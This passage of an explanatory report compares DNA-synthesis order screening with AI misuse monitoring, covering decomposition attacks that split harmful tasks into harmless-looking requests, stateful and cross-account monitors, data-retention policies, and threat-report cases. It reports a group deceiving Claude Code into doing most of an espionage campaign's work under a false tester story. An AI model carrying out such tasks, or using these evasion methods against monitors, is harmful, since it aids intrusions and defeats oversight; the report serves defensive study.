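| United States | National policy of November 2026, taking effect in phases | Only for purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | No |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Not yet; the proposal would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |

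Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt its act in 2027. Member states would audit providers, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

The biggest change in the US policy is external testing, which CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* contrasts with the earlier reliance on suppliers' own declarations. NIST will test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

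The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who worries about the many machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it.

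*A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and suppliers that do screen have to compete with them on price and speed. Two bills in Congress would require screening more widely. The think tank FAI helped organise an open letter on the subject. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

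The manufacturers' support for regulation makes sense if they already screen orders, because a law would impose the same cost on their competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a law could favour large firms, which can absorb compliance costs more easily. They propose public standards and a wider market in screening services so that small suppliers needn't build their own systems.

A US law would also affect foreign suppliers, because any company selling to American customers would have to comply. Those customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think the law could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That seems plausible for companies that apply one procedure to everyone, but a supplier could screen only its American orders.

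### Proteins designed by AI

Screening by resemblance works less well when AI can design a protein that works like a known one but looks different. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, October 2025) reports how well commercial screening software detected such designs. heise online's *Study* describes a test of four screening systems on more than 75,000 AI-generated variants of known dangerous proteins.

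Before the software update, the screening tools missed thousands of variants. After it, according to Donlon, they caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. These figures don't measure the improvement precisely, because the first is a count across all the variants and the second is a rate for only the most dangerous ones. But they show that developers could improve existing tools considerably without waiting for a new kind of screening.

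It is less clear how much danger the missed sequences posed. The researchers tested computer predictions, so nobody knows how the proteins would behave in the real world, and some might not work at all.

The researchers worked with the companies and their software suppliers to fix the weakness before it became widely known. AI companies could handle newly discovered jailbreaks the same way. But every variant in the study started from a protein already known to be dangerous. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said the harder problem is predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous.

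### What one supplier can't see

Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested, shipped parts of a dangerous virus's genome to a fictitious organisation.

Each provider saw only its own order, so more accurate software at each company would help only where a single part is suspicious by itself. The buyer in this test was also fictitious, and a careful customer check might have stopped some of the shipments regardless of what they contained. The result is therefore evidence of both weak customer checks and poor coordination.

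According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the new US policy but raises the same concern, that a would-be terrorist could still divide purchases among suppliers.

Suppliers could address this by sharing information. Zakaria and colleagues want legally protected channels for exchanging anonymised data on rejected sequences and on attempts to get round the checks. They also mention proposals for a "safe harbour", which would protect companies that share such information. Under the new US policy, screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which could then notice when the same customer tries several companies.

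But an order that nobody flags never reaches the FBI. To recognise a project split across suppliers, somebody would have to compare ordinary orders from many of them and know enough about the customers to tell which orders belong together. Researchers have begun to develop software that checks several orders at once, though Zakaria and colleagues call these capabilities nascent.

Such a system would be intrusive. Drug companies are among the largest buyers of synthetic DNA, and a sequence they order may be the unpublished design of their next product. Anyone who could read a shared database would learn what hundreds of competitors were working on. A list of refused orders would also be sensitive, since a thief could use it to learn which sequences worry the experts. Removing customers' names would reduce the harm to privacy but also remove the easiest way to connect two orders from the same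 buyer. Giving each customer a consistent code would preserve that connection, provided that suppliers had verified the customer's identity.

Sharing information about suspicious customers is even harder internationally. Mehta and Hopkins report that mistrust between the United States and China can discourage companies from sharing it, although large Chinese providers such as BGI belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC).

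A shared database would also cost money, because somebody has to run it, keep it secure and investigate the matches, most of which would presumably be innocent. Drew Endy of Stanford already doubts that NIST will get enough money for its new duties, and Esvelt expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers. Zakaria and colleagues cite analyses from the UK and the EU in which the benefits of screening outweigh its costs, but those analyses are about screening orders, and a shared database would need its own justification.

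How many providers take part matters as much as how the screening is designed. Of more than 700 known providers worldwide, only 69 have screening that outsiders can identify. Suppose a project needs ten parts, and the buyer picks a different supplier at random for each. If one supplier in ten shared its orders, the database would contain one of the parts on average. If eight in ten did, it would contain eight on average, which might be enough to recognise the project.

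A dishonest buyer wouldn't choose a company at random. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has two goals for 2030: more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers, and enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily tell which companies might let an order through. The public list of approved US suppliers helps honest laboratories find a certified company, but it reduces that secrecy by also showing which companies aren't certified.

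A cheaper alternative is for each supplier to keep its own records and open them to investigators when they have a reason to look. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* argues that records help even when no single sequence would raise concern, and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know it can be traced. Separate records protect trade secrets much better than a common database, but they are weaker as prevention because investigators may have no reason to look until the pieces of DNA have arrived.

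### How much an AI provider could copy

The sequence of checks used for DNA orders would also suit AI. An AI provider can screen everything automatically and ask about the user only when a request is risky, so most users face no questions. It can also have outsiders test the screen repeatedly, as NIST is due to do for DNA. The test purchases show the risk of judging each request separately, but an AI company can at least compare the requests within one account without asking a competitor for data.

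Software can check DNA orders against a list because a toxin gene has a definite sequence, and the software can measure how closely an order resembles it. Advice can't be checked this way, because a model can explain the same laboratory step in thousands of ways and in any language, and a sentence that is harmless in a textbook may give someone the information they lack to carry out a harmful plan. Lists remain useful for a few kinds of AI output, such as DNA sequences or copies of known malware, but a classifier for ordinary advice has to interpret meaning.

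DNA screening is moving toward predicting what a sequence does as well as looking for a match, because a match won't be enough once AI can change a protein's sequence while preserving its function. The software will then make more mistakes that nobody can settle by checking a list. A DNA supplier can at least phone the customer before shipping a doubtful order, but an AI provider seldom has time to do that.

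## Which control catches a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests?

An AI provider that judges each request alone is in the same position as the DNA suppliers in the test purchases, which each saw only their own part of the order.

Input screening and output screening can both miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests. A thief who asks about a program one part at a time sends questions that its maintainer might also send. A more accurate classifier doesn't help, because "harmless" is the correct score for each exchange. Even an exchange classifier, which evaluates a question and its answer together, doesn't compare one exchange with another. Glukhov and colleagues described the problem early on in *LLM Censorship* (2023), as did Jones and colleagues in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024).

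A stricter screen could block the harmless-looking requests, but it would also block every maintainer who makes them. Stateful monitoring, which judges linked requests together, has a better chance of catching the project. In tests, it catches more split projects than checking each request separately does, but it still misses some and flags honest users.

### Ordinary questions before an attack

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. While preparing, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues note that he did not ask it directly how to build a bomb.

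Hobby shooters and people planning a party ask such questions too, and a search engine can answer most of them, so refusing him would probably have denied him little. There is also no sign that he split up his questions to avoid detection, since people planning almost anything ask about one thing at a time. The case is good evidence that a real attack can leave only ordinary-looking requests behind, but much weaker evidence that a monitor would have stopped him, because a few questions like these are little to judge a person by.

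### How much does splitting help?

To measure the effect, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a guarded model refuses, that a weak model without safeguards gets wrong, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. Existing tests didn't meet all three conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in one leading set on misuse, so an attacker would have had almost no refusals to get around. Weak models could answer most of the questions in another set.

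The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity to make them harder and more harmful. They started with 4,800 candidates and kept the 4,042 for which several strong models willing to answer agreed on the answer. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of these. The researchers then discarded every question that weak models could answer in more than one run out of five, which left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

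Seven models received the biology questions, first directly and then in parts. The table shows the share of questions that the attacker answered correctly.

| Model | Asked directly | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
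| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most against the models that were best at refusing direct requests. It added 49 percentage points for GPT-5 but fewer than four for o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. Splitting also worked far better on GPT-5 than any of the four jailbreaks the researchers tried, the best of which reached 18.7%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current assistants. The test is also small, and some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses because the questions are multiple-choice. But the gap for GPT-5 is too large to be due to luck.

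GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so many of them evidently didn't pass as harmless. A provider that keeps a record of each account can see when an attacker's requests are repeatedly refused.

### Reading one user's history

Brown and colleagues next tested whether a monitor could recognise the parts. Their score was the chance that the monitor would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The harmless requests came from questions that models readily answer on the same subjects, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising a topic.

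Llama Guard, a freely available classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on parts of a divided question when it judged each request separately. Training it on examples of these same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but the parts were still harder to recognise.

The researchers then gave the monitor a memory. For each simulated user, it kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of 10 to 400. Because it chose the most suspicious requests rather than the most recent, early warning signs stayed in view. A language model then read the saved requests together and judged the user.

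With this history, the trained version of Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model probably gained more because the task requires working out how the requests fit together.

With a score of 0.86, the monitor still gets the order wrong in about one comparison in seven. Attackers who adapted to the monitor could also raise its false-positive rate significantly. The monitor is therefore too unreliable to use for closing accounts automatically when nearly all users are honest.

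### How weak evidence adds up

Some invented numbers show what a history can contribute. Suppose that one user in 100,000 has a harmful project, and that each request in a user's history is 1.5 times as likely to come from such a project as from honest work. If the requests are independent, the odds that the user is harmful after *n* of them are

1/99,999 × 1.5ⁿ.

| Linked requests | Probability that the user is harmful |
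|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 5 | 0.0076% |
| 20 | 3.2% |
| 29 | 56% |
| 40 | 99% |

A classifier that looks at one request has almost no evidence of a harmful project. After five requests the probability of such a project is still under 0.01%, but after 20 it is about 3%, more than 3,000 times the starting probability.

At 3%, automatically blocking every user with such a history would cut off about 30 honest people for each harmful one. Human review is much easier to justify, because a reviewer would find one harmful project in every 31 of these accounts on average, compared with one in every 100,000 accounts picked at random. The reviewer can also learn things that aren't in the requests, for instance by asking who owns the server the user wants to test. Meanwhile, the provider could use a fallback for the account's riskier requests, which would inconvenience an honest user relatively little.

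The result depends on the provider linking all 20 requests. If it sees them as four unconnected groups of five, the probability for each group stays under 0.01%, so no one reviews the requests.

Multiplying the evidence from each request also assumes that the requests are independent, which they often aren't. A student on a security course may ask 20 suspicious questions in a month, all because of the same course. Once a reviewer knows about the course, the twentieth question adds almost no evidence to the first. A monitor that treats each question as new evidence will be far too suspicious of students and specialists.

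The figure of 1.5 is an assumption too. If honest users send the same parts as often as harmful users do, the ratio is 1, and additional requests don't raise the probability. The combination of requests is then the only evidence left. Many people might ask about a program's login page, its backup schedule or its error messages, but far fewer have a reason to ask about all three for a company they don't work for. To detect this, a monitor has to assess the requests together as well as add up their scores.

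### Linking requests from different accounts

A monitor that follows one account misses a project spread over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups requests by content, regardless of which account sent them (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*).

An ordinary monitor first reads each new request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It compares the new embedding, *e*, with the centre, *c*, of each existing cluster of related requests, and chooses the cluster for which the product

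*e* · *c*

is largest. If even the largest product falls below a set limit, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the chosen one, whose centre shifts slightly towards it.

Grouping past conversations into clusters makes comparing new requests with them fast enough to do while people wait for their answers. If a provider has a million past conversations in 2,000 clusters, the system makes 2,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million.

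The system stores the most suspicious requests in each cluster, without duplicates, and adds up the highest suspicion scores among them. If the total passes a threshold, and enough of the requests are at least mildly suspicious individually, a language model reads the new request alongside the related ones and decides whether to refuse it. The same model also reviews any new request that is suspicious by itself but not suspicious enough for an outright refusal.

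Suppose the thief sends five requests from five accounts and each scores 0.3. If the provider refuses single requests only above 0.8, all five get through. But if it also looks closer at any cluster whose scores total more than 1.2, these requests qualify with a total of 1.5, and the language model finds five accounts asking about the same company's server. It still has to distinguish the thief from five of the company's own engineers, whose questions could look very similar.

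This closer look takes time, but few requests need it. For about 99% of traffic, the extra delay was negligible.

To test the system, the researchers built an attack in which an open-weight model coordinated stronger agents that each had only part of a cybersecurity task. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every task split within a single conversation but only about 20% of those split across accounts. The researchers then mixed cross-account attacks into harmless traffic and compared the standard monitor with the stateful monitor. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

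| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing activity across accounts caught about 11 more attacks in every 100 at the same false-positive rate. When catching 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor produced fewer than half as many false positives. It also flagged attacks about 30% earlier, which matters when the later steps do the most damage.

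But real traffic has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the researchers found that the advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. If only ten conversations in a million were harmful, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean interrupting about 14,700 harmless conversations to catch at most ten harmful ones. A provider would have to set much stricter thresholds for flagging before people could review the flags, and the monitor would then miss more attacks.

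Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made over 100,000 attempts and exposed two weaknesses. Parts of one project could end up in separate clusters, and ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory long enough to cause false positives. The researchers changed the design to reduce both.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse similar attempts from one account to the next. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping fairly early. Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

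*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that no monitor relying on requests alone can keep stopping persistent attackers who use accounts the provider can't link, unless it also blocks many honest users. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, so they help even though they reveal nothing about the user's purpose.

### An alarm at the right moment

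A monitor can recognise a harmful project and still act at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this on artificial transcripts of an AI agent. In 582 of them, a user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests within one conversation. The researchers paired these with harmless conversations and let each monitor flag up to 10% of the harmless ones.

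Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful conversations. The simplest, which read only the agent's current message, caught 78%, while one that used the same model but read the whole conversation caught 96%. So context makes a considerable difference even within a single conversation.

The monitors did much worse when the researchers also required the first alarm to come at the right time. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent had committed itself to something harmful, but no later than the action that completed the user's goal. The monitors met that standard in only 14% to 50% of cases. Almost all badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

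An early alarm is useful to a reviewer, who can wait and watch. It is much less useful as a reason to stop the agent, because honest people take the same preparatory steps. The monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% overall but timed its alarm well in only 17% of cases, so it would work better for alerting a review team than for blocking automatically.

Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. The flags may still be worth keeping for a control that judges users over time, because the user asked for harmful help even though the agent refused.

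A false-positive rate of 10% is also very generous. It would flag 100,000 of every million harmless conversations, at least twice the rate at which Fable 5's safeguards triggered at launch. The catch rates are probably higher than a provider would achieve against a careful attacker, because the simulated users weren't trying to evade the monitors.

### The price is stored conversations

A provider can't compare today's request with last week's if it has deleted last week's. Some business customers chose an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider deletes requests and answers once it has processed them.

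On June 9, 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models. By default, it now keeps requests to Mythos-class models, and their answers, for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The class includes the public Fable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Consumers saw no change, because the company already kept their conversations.

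Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. In 2025, for example, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more recent operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions.

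Stored data can also help honest users. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it would use the data to find and reduce false positives, and would not train new models on it. By default, none of its employees can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter.

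Customers still objected. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported the day after the launch that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains the worry that an investigation could expose customer data and company secrets to a rival. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that using these models voided any zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out.

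Anthropic can keep flagged content beyond the 30-day limit, for up to two years according to Windows Central. Because harmful users are so rare, most flags are probably wrong, so much of the content that Anthropic keeps longest, and that its reviewers are most likely to read, may belong to honest customers. A single wrong flag could breach a law firm's or hospital's duty of confidentiality.

Anthropic expected the resistance. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company called the rule essential but said it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it.

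OpenAI took a different approach with Private Safety Processing, a system it previewed on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure or in encrypted storage that only the customer has the keys to. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how severe it is, but its staff never see the text.

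About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers hold the data themselves. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen login details. Flags go directly to the customer. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public beta by late November, and Pogorelec reports that each alert is a "Safety Case" containing neither requests nor answers.

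CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls the change a reversal, but it is only a partial one. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time until they move to the new system, while the 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else. The new system still stores conversations, but on the customer's servers. This protects a bank's secrets from an AI company but does little for the privacy of the bank's employees, because the bank can now read their conversations.

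Both systems also make the provider rely more on automated judgement. In the earlier example, 20 requests justified a review because a person could look into the details. If OpenAI can't read the conversation, it has to decide what to do from a category and a severity rating, and a customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the text the system was meant to protect. Anthropic leaves the review to the customer, who may be misusing the model.

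Providers could intrude less on privacy by keeping less data. In the example, the calculation needs only one running score per account, which providers could keep after deleting the text to help detect slow projects. But nobody could tell from the score how the requests fit together, and an honest user would find it very hard to challenge when nobody still had the conversations behind it.

### What no single provider can see

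Stateful monitoring can cover only the requests in the provider's own records, and sometimes not all of those. Pogorelec reports that when customers use Anthropic's safeguards through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and all of the data stays in its environment. If a project used both services, each company would presumably have only some of its requests.

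The same thing happens when a user divides a project among competing AI companies, much as a buyer can divide a DNA order among suppliers. If four companies each receive five of the 20 requests in the example, each will estimate the probability of harm at below 0.01%, although together they could have reached an estimate of 3%.

Companies could share short alerts giving a category and a severity, which would reveal far less than sharing conversations. But they would need to recognize when two accounts belong to the same person and decide how much suspicion justifies telling a competitor about a customer. Sharing only strong warnings wouldn't catch the project, because none of the four companies would have one. They would have to compare weak suspicions about a very large number of honest people.

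Requests to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer don't appear in any provider's records. Both studies led by Brown assume that attackers have such a model. Attackers can use it to plan the project and combine the answers, so the provider sees only the requests made between those two steps.

Providers still have some influence as long as open-weight models need help from stronger agents. In the 2026 study, the open-weight model solved none of the difficult cybersecurity tasks by itself, but 36.7% to 40.0% of them when it coordinated the stronger agents. Those agents gave the attacker abilities it lacked, so better monitoring by their provider could have blocked some of that help.

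As open-weight models improve, attackers will need fewer answers from guarded ones, and each history will contain less evidence. A project that takes 20 requests today might take five in a year, which in the example would lower the probability from 3% to under 0.01%. But those five would probably cover the hardest steps, which a classifier may recognise more easily. If each request were eight times as likely to come from a harmful project as from a harmless one, instead of 1.5 times, five requests would raise the probability to about 25%.

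## Which control catches a user who hides or misstates the purpose?

Stateful monitoring works when a user's requests together reveal a project that the provider would stop. But a thief who claims that a company hired him to test its systems doesn't need to hide the project, because a real tester would send the same requests. To catch him, the provider has to find out that the company didn't hire him.

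### A false reason, a false identity or a hidden aim

The thief in this example gives a false reason. He could also open an account with forged papers or steal a real tester's login. Or he could give his real identity, pass every check and hide his aim, as the FBI believes the anthrax scientist Bruce Ivins did.

| Disguise | What it can defeat | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| False reason | Screens and models that give more help to people with a good reason | Output checks that ignore the user's story; asking the supposed client |
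| False or borrowed identity | Identity checks, regional blocks, bans, the record kept on each account | Input and output screening; monitoring that links accounts |
| Hidden aim | Identity checks, declared use, trusted access | Monitoring of conduct; colleagues who report their suspicions |

Screening still works when a user gives a false identity, because a classifier gives a request the same score whoever sends it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity to train its own model. Zhipu had many fraudulent accounts, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

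Output checks are less dependable against a user who gives a false reason, because they help only if the danger is in the text. A Chinese studio used Claude to write as the matches on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake profiles were used to chat with at least 25,000 real people, who paid to continue. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the payments or the deception. A flirtatious message is harmless if the reader knows that a machine wrote it, so a checker that saw only the output had very little reason to flag it.

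### Spies who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the switch from looking for flaws to exploiting them.

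The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At the peak of that activity, Claude was performing several operations per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

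This was too late for some victims, whose data the group had already stolen. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams, and a ban on Claude accounts wouldn't affect that access. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the story worked.

Speed was a useful clue but a poor test of purpose, since an honest tester's agent works fast too. The clearer difference was permission. A real tester has a client who can confirm the job, and these operators had about 30 targets that would have denied hiring them. Suppose a provider had checked one job in ten, chosen at random, by contacting the target. The chance that a false tester with 30 targets escapes every check is

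0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

An honest tester with 30 clients would face about three such calls. The provider would have to know the target of each job, which is easier when an agent runs the commands than when a chatbot only gives advice. Some clients would also object to an AI company learning about their security tests. Still, checking whether a tester has permission is much easier than checking what the tester intends.

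### Job applicants who needed help with the lie

The fake job applicants mentioned earlier deceived employers but were much more open with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes banning dozens of accounts used to write CVs and cover letters for invented people and to invent other people as their references. After apparently getting jobs, the users had ChatGPT do some of the work. They also asked it for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls or logged in from countries where they weren't supposed to be.

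The pattern matched tactics that Microsoft and Google had already linked to a scheme, possibly run for North Korea, in which workers take jobs at Western companies under false names to earn money for the state. OpenAI couldn't determine where the users were or how much damage they had done. At least some had apparently been hired before OpenAI discovered and banned them.

A few months later, OpenAI found similar campaigns in which core operators tried to automate CV writing and looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops, while others, probably contractors, filled in applications. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that using AI at every step made the operators more efficient but also exposed more of their work to investigators.

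Users who disguise their purpose can expose themselves, because they often have to describe their actual problem to get useful help. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. A Chinese influence operation had ChatGPT draft a performance review that described step by step how staff had set up the operation. However, a single request that seems revealing can be innocent, since many honest employees would also like an excuse to miss a video call.

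### What gave people away in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. OpenAI's investigators also follow small leads to larger operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how they started with some AI-generated social media posts and found a supposed expert institute in Israel that people in Russia were promoting. The table adds cases from Anthropic's September report.

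| Case | Disguise | What gave it away | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert institute promoted from Russia | Claimed to be based in Israel | AI-generated posts | The campaign had reached fairly small audiences |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Posed as local journalism | A tip from outside investigators | A radio station was broadcasting it daily |
| Research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible | A reseller hid the users' location | A classifier's block, then the name of a military institute | Claude had refused the flagged requests, but the research continued |
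| Grant application for research on relatives of smallpox | A reseller's account, opened with a random email address | The account shared internet connections with a banned group | Claude had drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Users hid what the software was for | Anthropic's own investigation | The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
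| Attacks on European political groups | API keys stolen from customers | Not published | After a month, the attacker had got into at least 14 of 42 targets |

In each of these cases, as far as the provider has said, it first noticed dangerous content, suspicious accounts or something an outsider pointed out, and then worked back to the user's purpose. It did not start by recognising that a stated reason was false. Users' small mistakes help providers work out the purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) mentions a hacker who had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to open a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another campaign, run by people who posed as Americans online but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese.

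A user's purpose may stay unclear even after an investigation. Anthropic banned two researchers who were using Claude to redesign toxins and study venoms. Its classifiers had mostly let the work through, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons and the research had plausible medical uses. Anthropic doesn't claim that either researcher intended harm. It banned them for using Claude from countries where it offers no service. A provider can establish a user's location much more easily than their purpose, but a researcher doing the same work in a permitted country would not have given Anthropic that reason to act.

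Bans also achieve less when a new identity is easy to get. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down the platform behind the chikungunya application, but its operator was back within days. The operator also used more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse, so the researchers could get help elsewhere even though Claude's safeguards had worked.

Some users sincerely misstate the purpose of their work because they don't know the real one. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign with its own research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local staff apparently had no idea who they worked for and did their research in good faith. Anthropic makes the same point about the Soviet biological weapons programme, where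 most scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An interview or a lie detector would have cleared such people, and only someone who knew about their employer could have understood what the work was for.

### The cases nobody caught

Threat reports describe only the people whom providers caught, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so the reports give a distorted picture of how disguise fails. Suppose 100 clumsy impostors and 100 careful ones use a model, and the provider catches 90 of the clumsy ones and 10 of the careful ones. Nine in ten of the known cases will be clumsy, although half the impostors were careful. The reports are good evidence that certain clues can expose people, but they can't show what share of disguised users a provider finds.

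The gap is widest for approved users who hide their aim. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models, and the company had seen no attempt to copy Mythos 5. This could mean that vetting works, that the access programmes are too new to have produced a case, or that a disloyal insider is very hard to notice.

There is some indirect evidence that people with real credentials misuse models. Two operators in a Chinese espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations were university students. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies the criminal had broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts a recent public credit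 for finding a flaw as evidence that an established testing firm is legitimate. Such a credit is good evidence of skill, which a thief can also have.

A clean record can also mislead. A freelance team building software for attack drones in Russia had nine accounts, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Averaging the team's conduct across all nine would have made it look mostly legitimate.

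Institutional affiliation is just as rough a guide to a user's purpose. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so treating everyone at those institutions as a weapon-maker would have been wrong most of the time.

### Thousands of accounts for one customer

Anthropic's figures on distillation (copying a model through its answers) show that an ordinary account proves little about its owner. Since February 2026 Anthropic has attributed unauthorised distillation campaigns to seven Chinese AI companies. They mostly reached Claude through resellers that opened accounts with false names and fake or stolen payment cards, or used stolen API keys. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts on their models.

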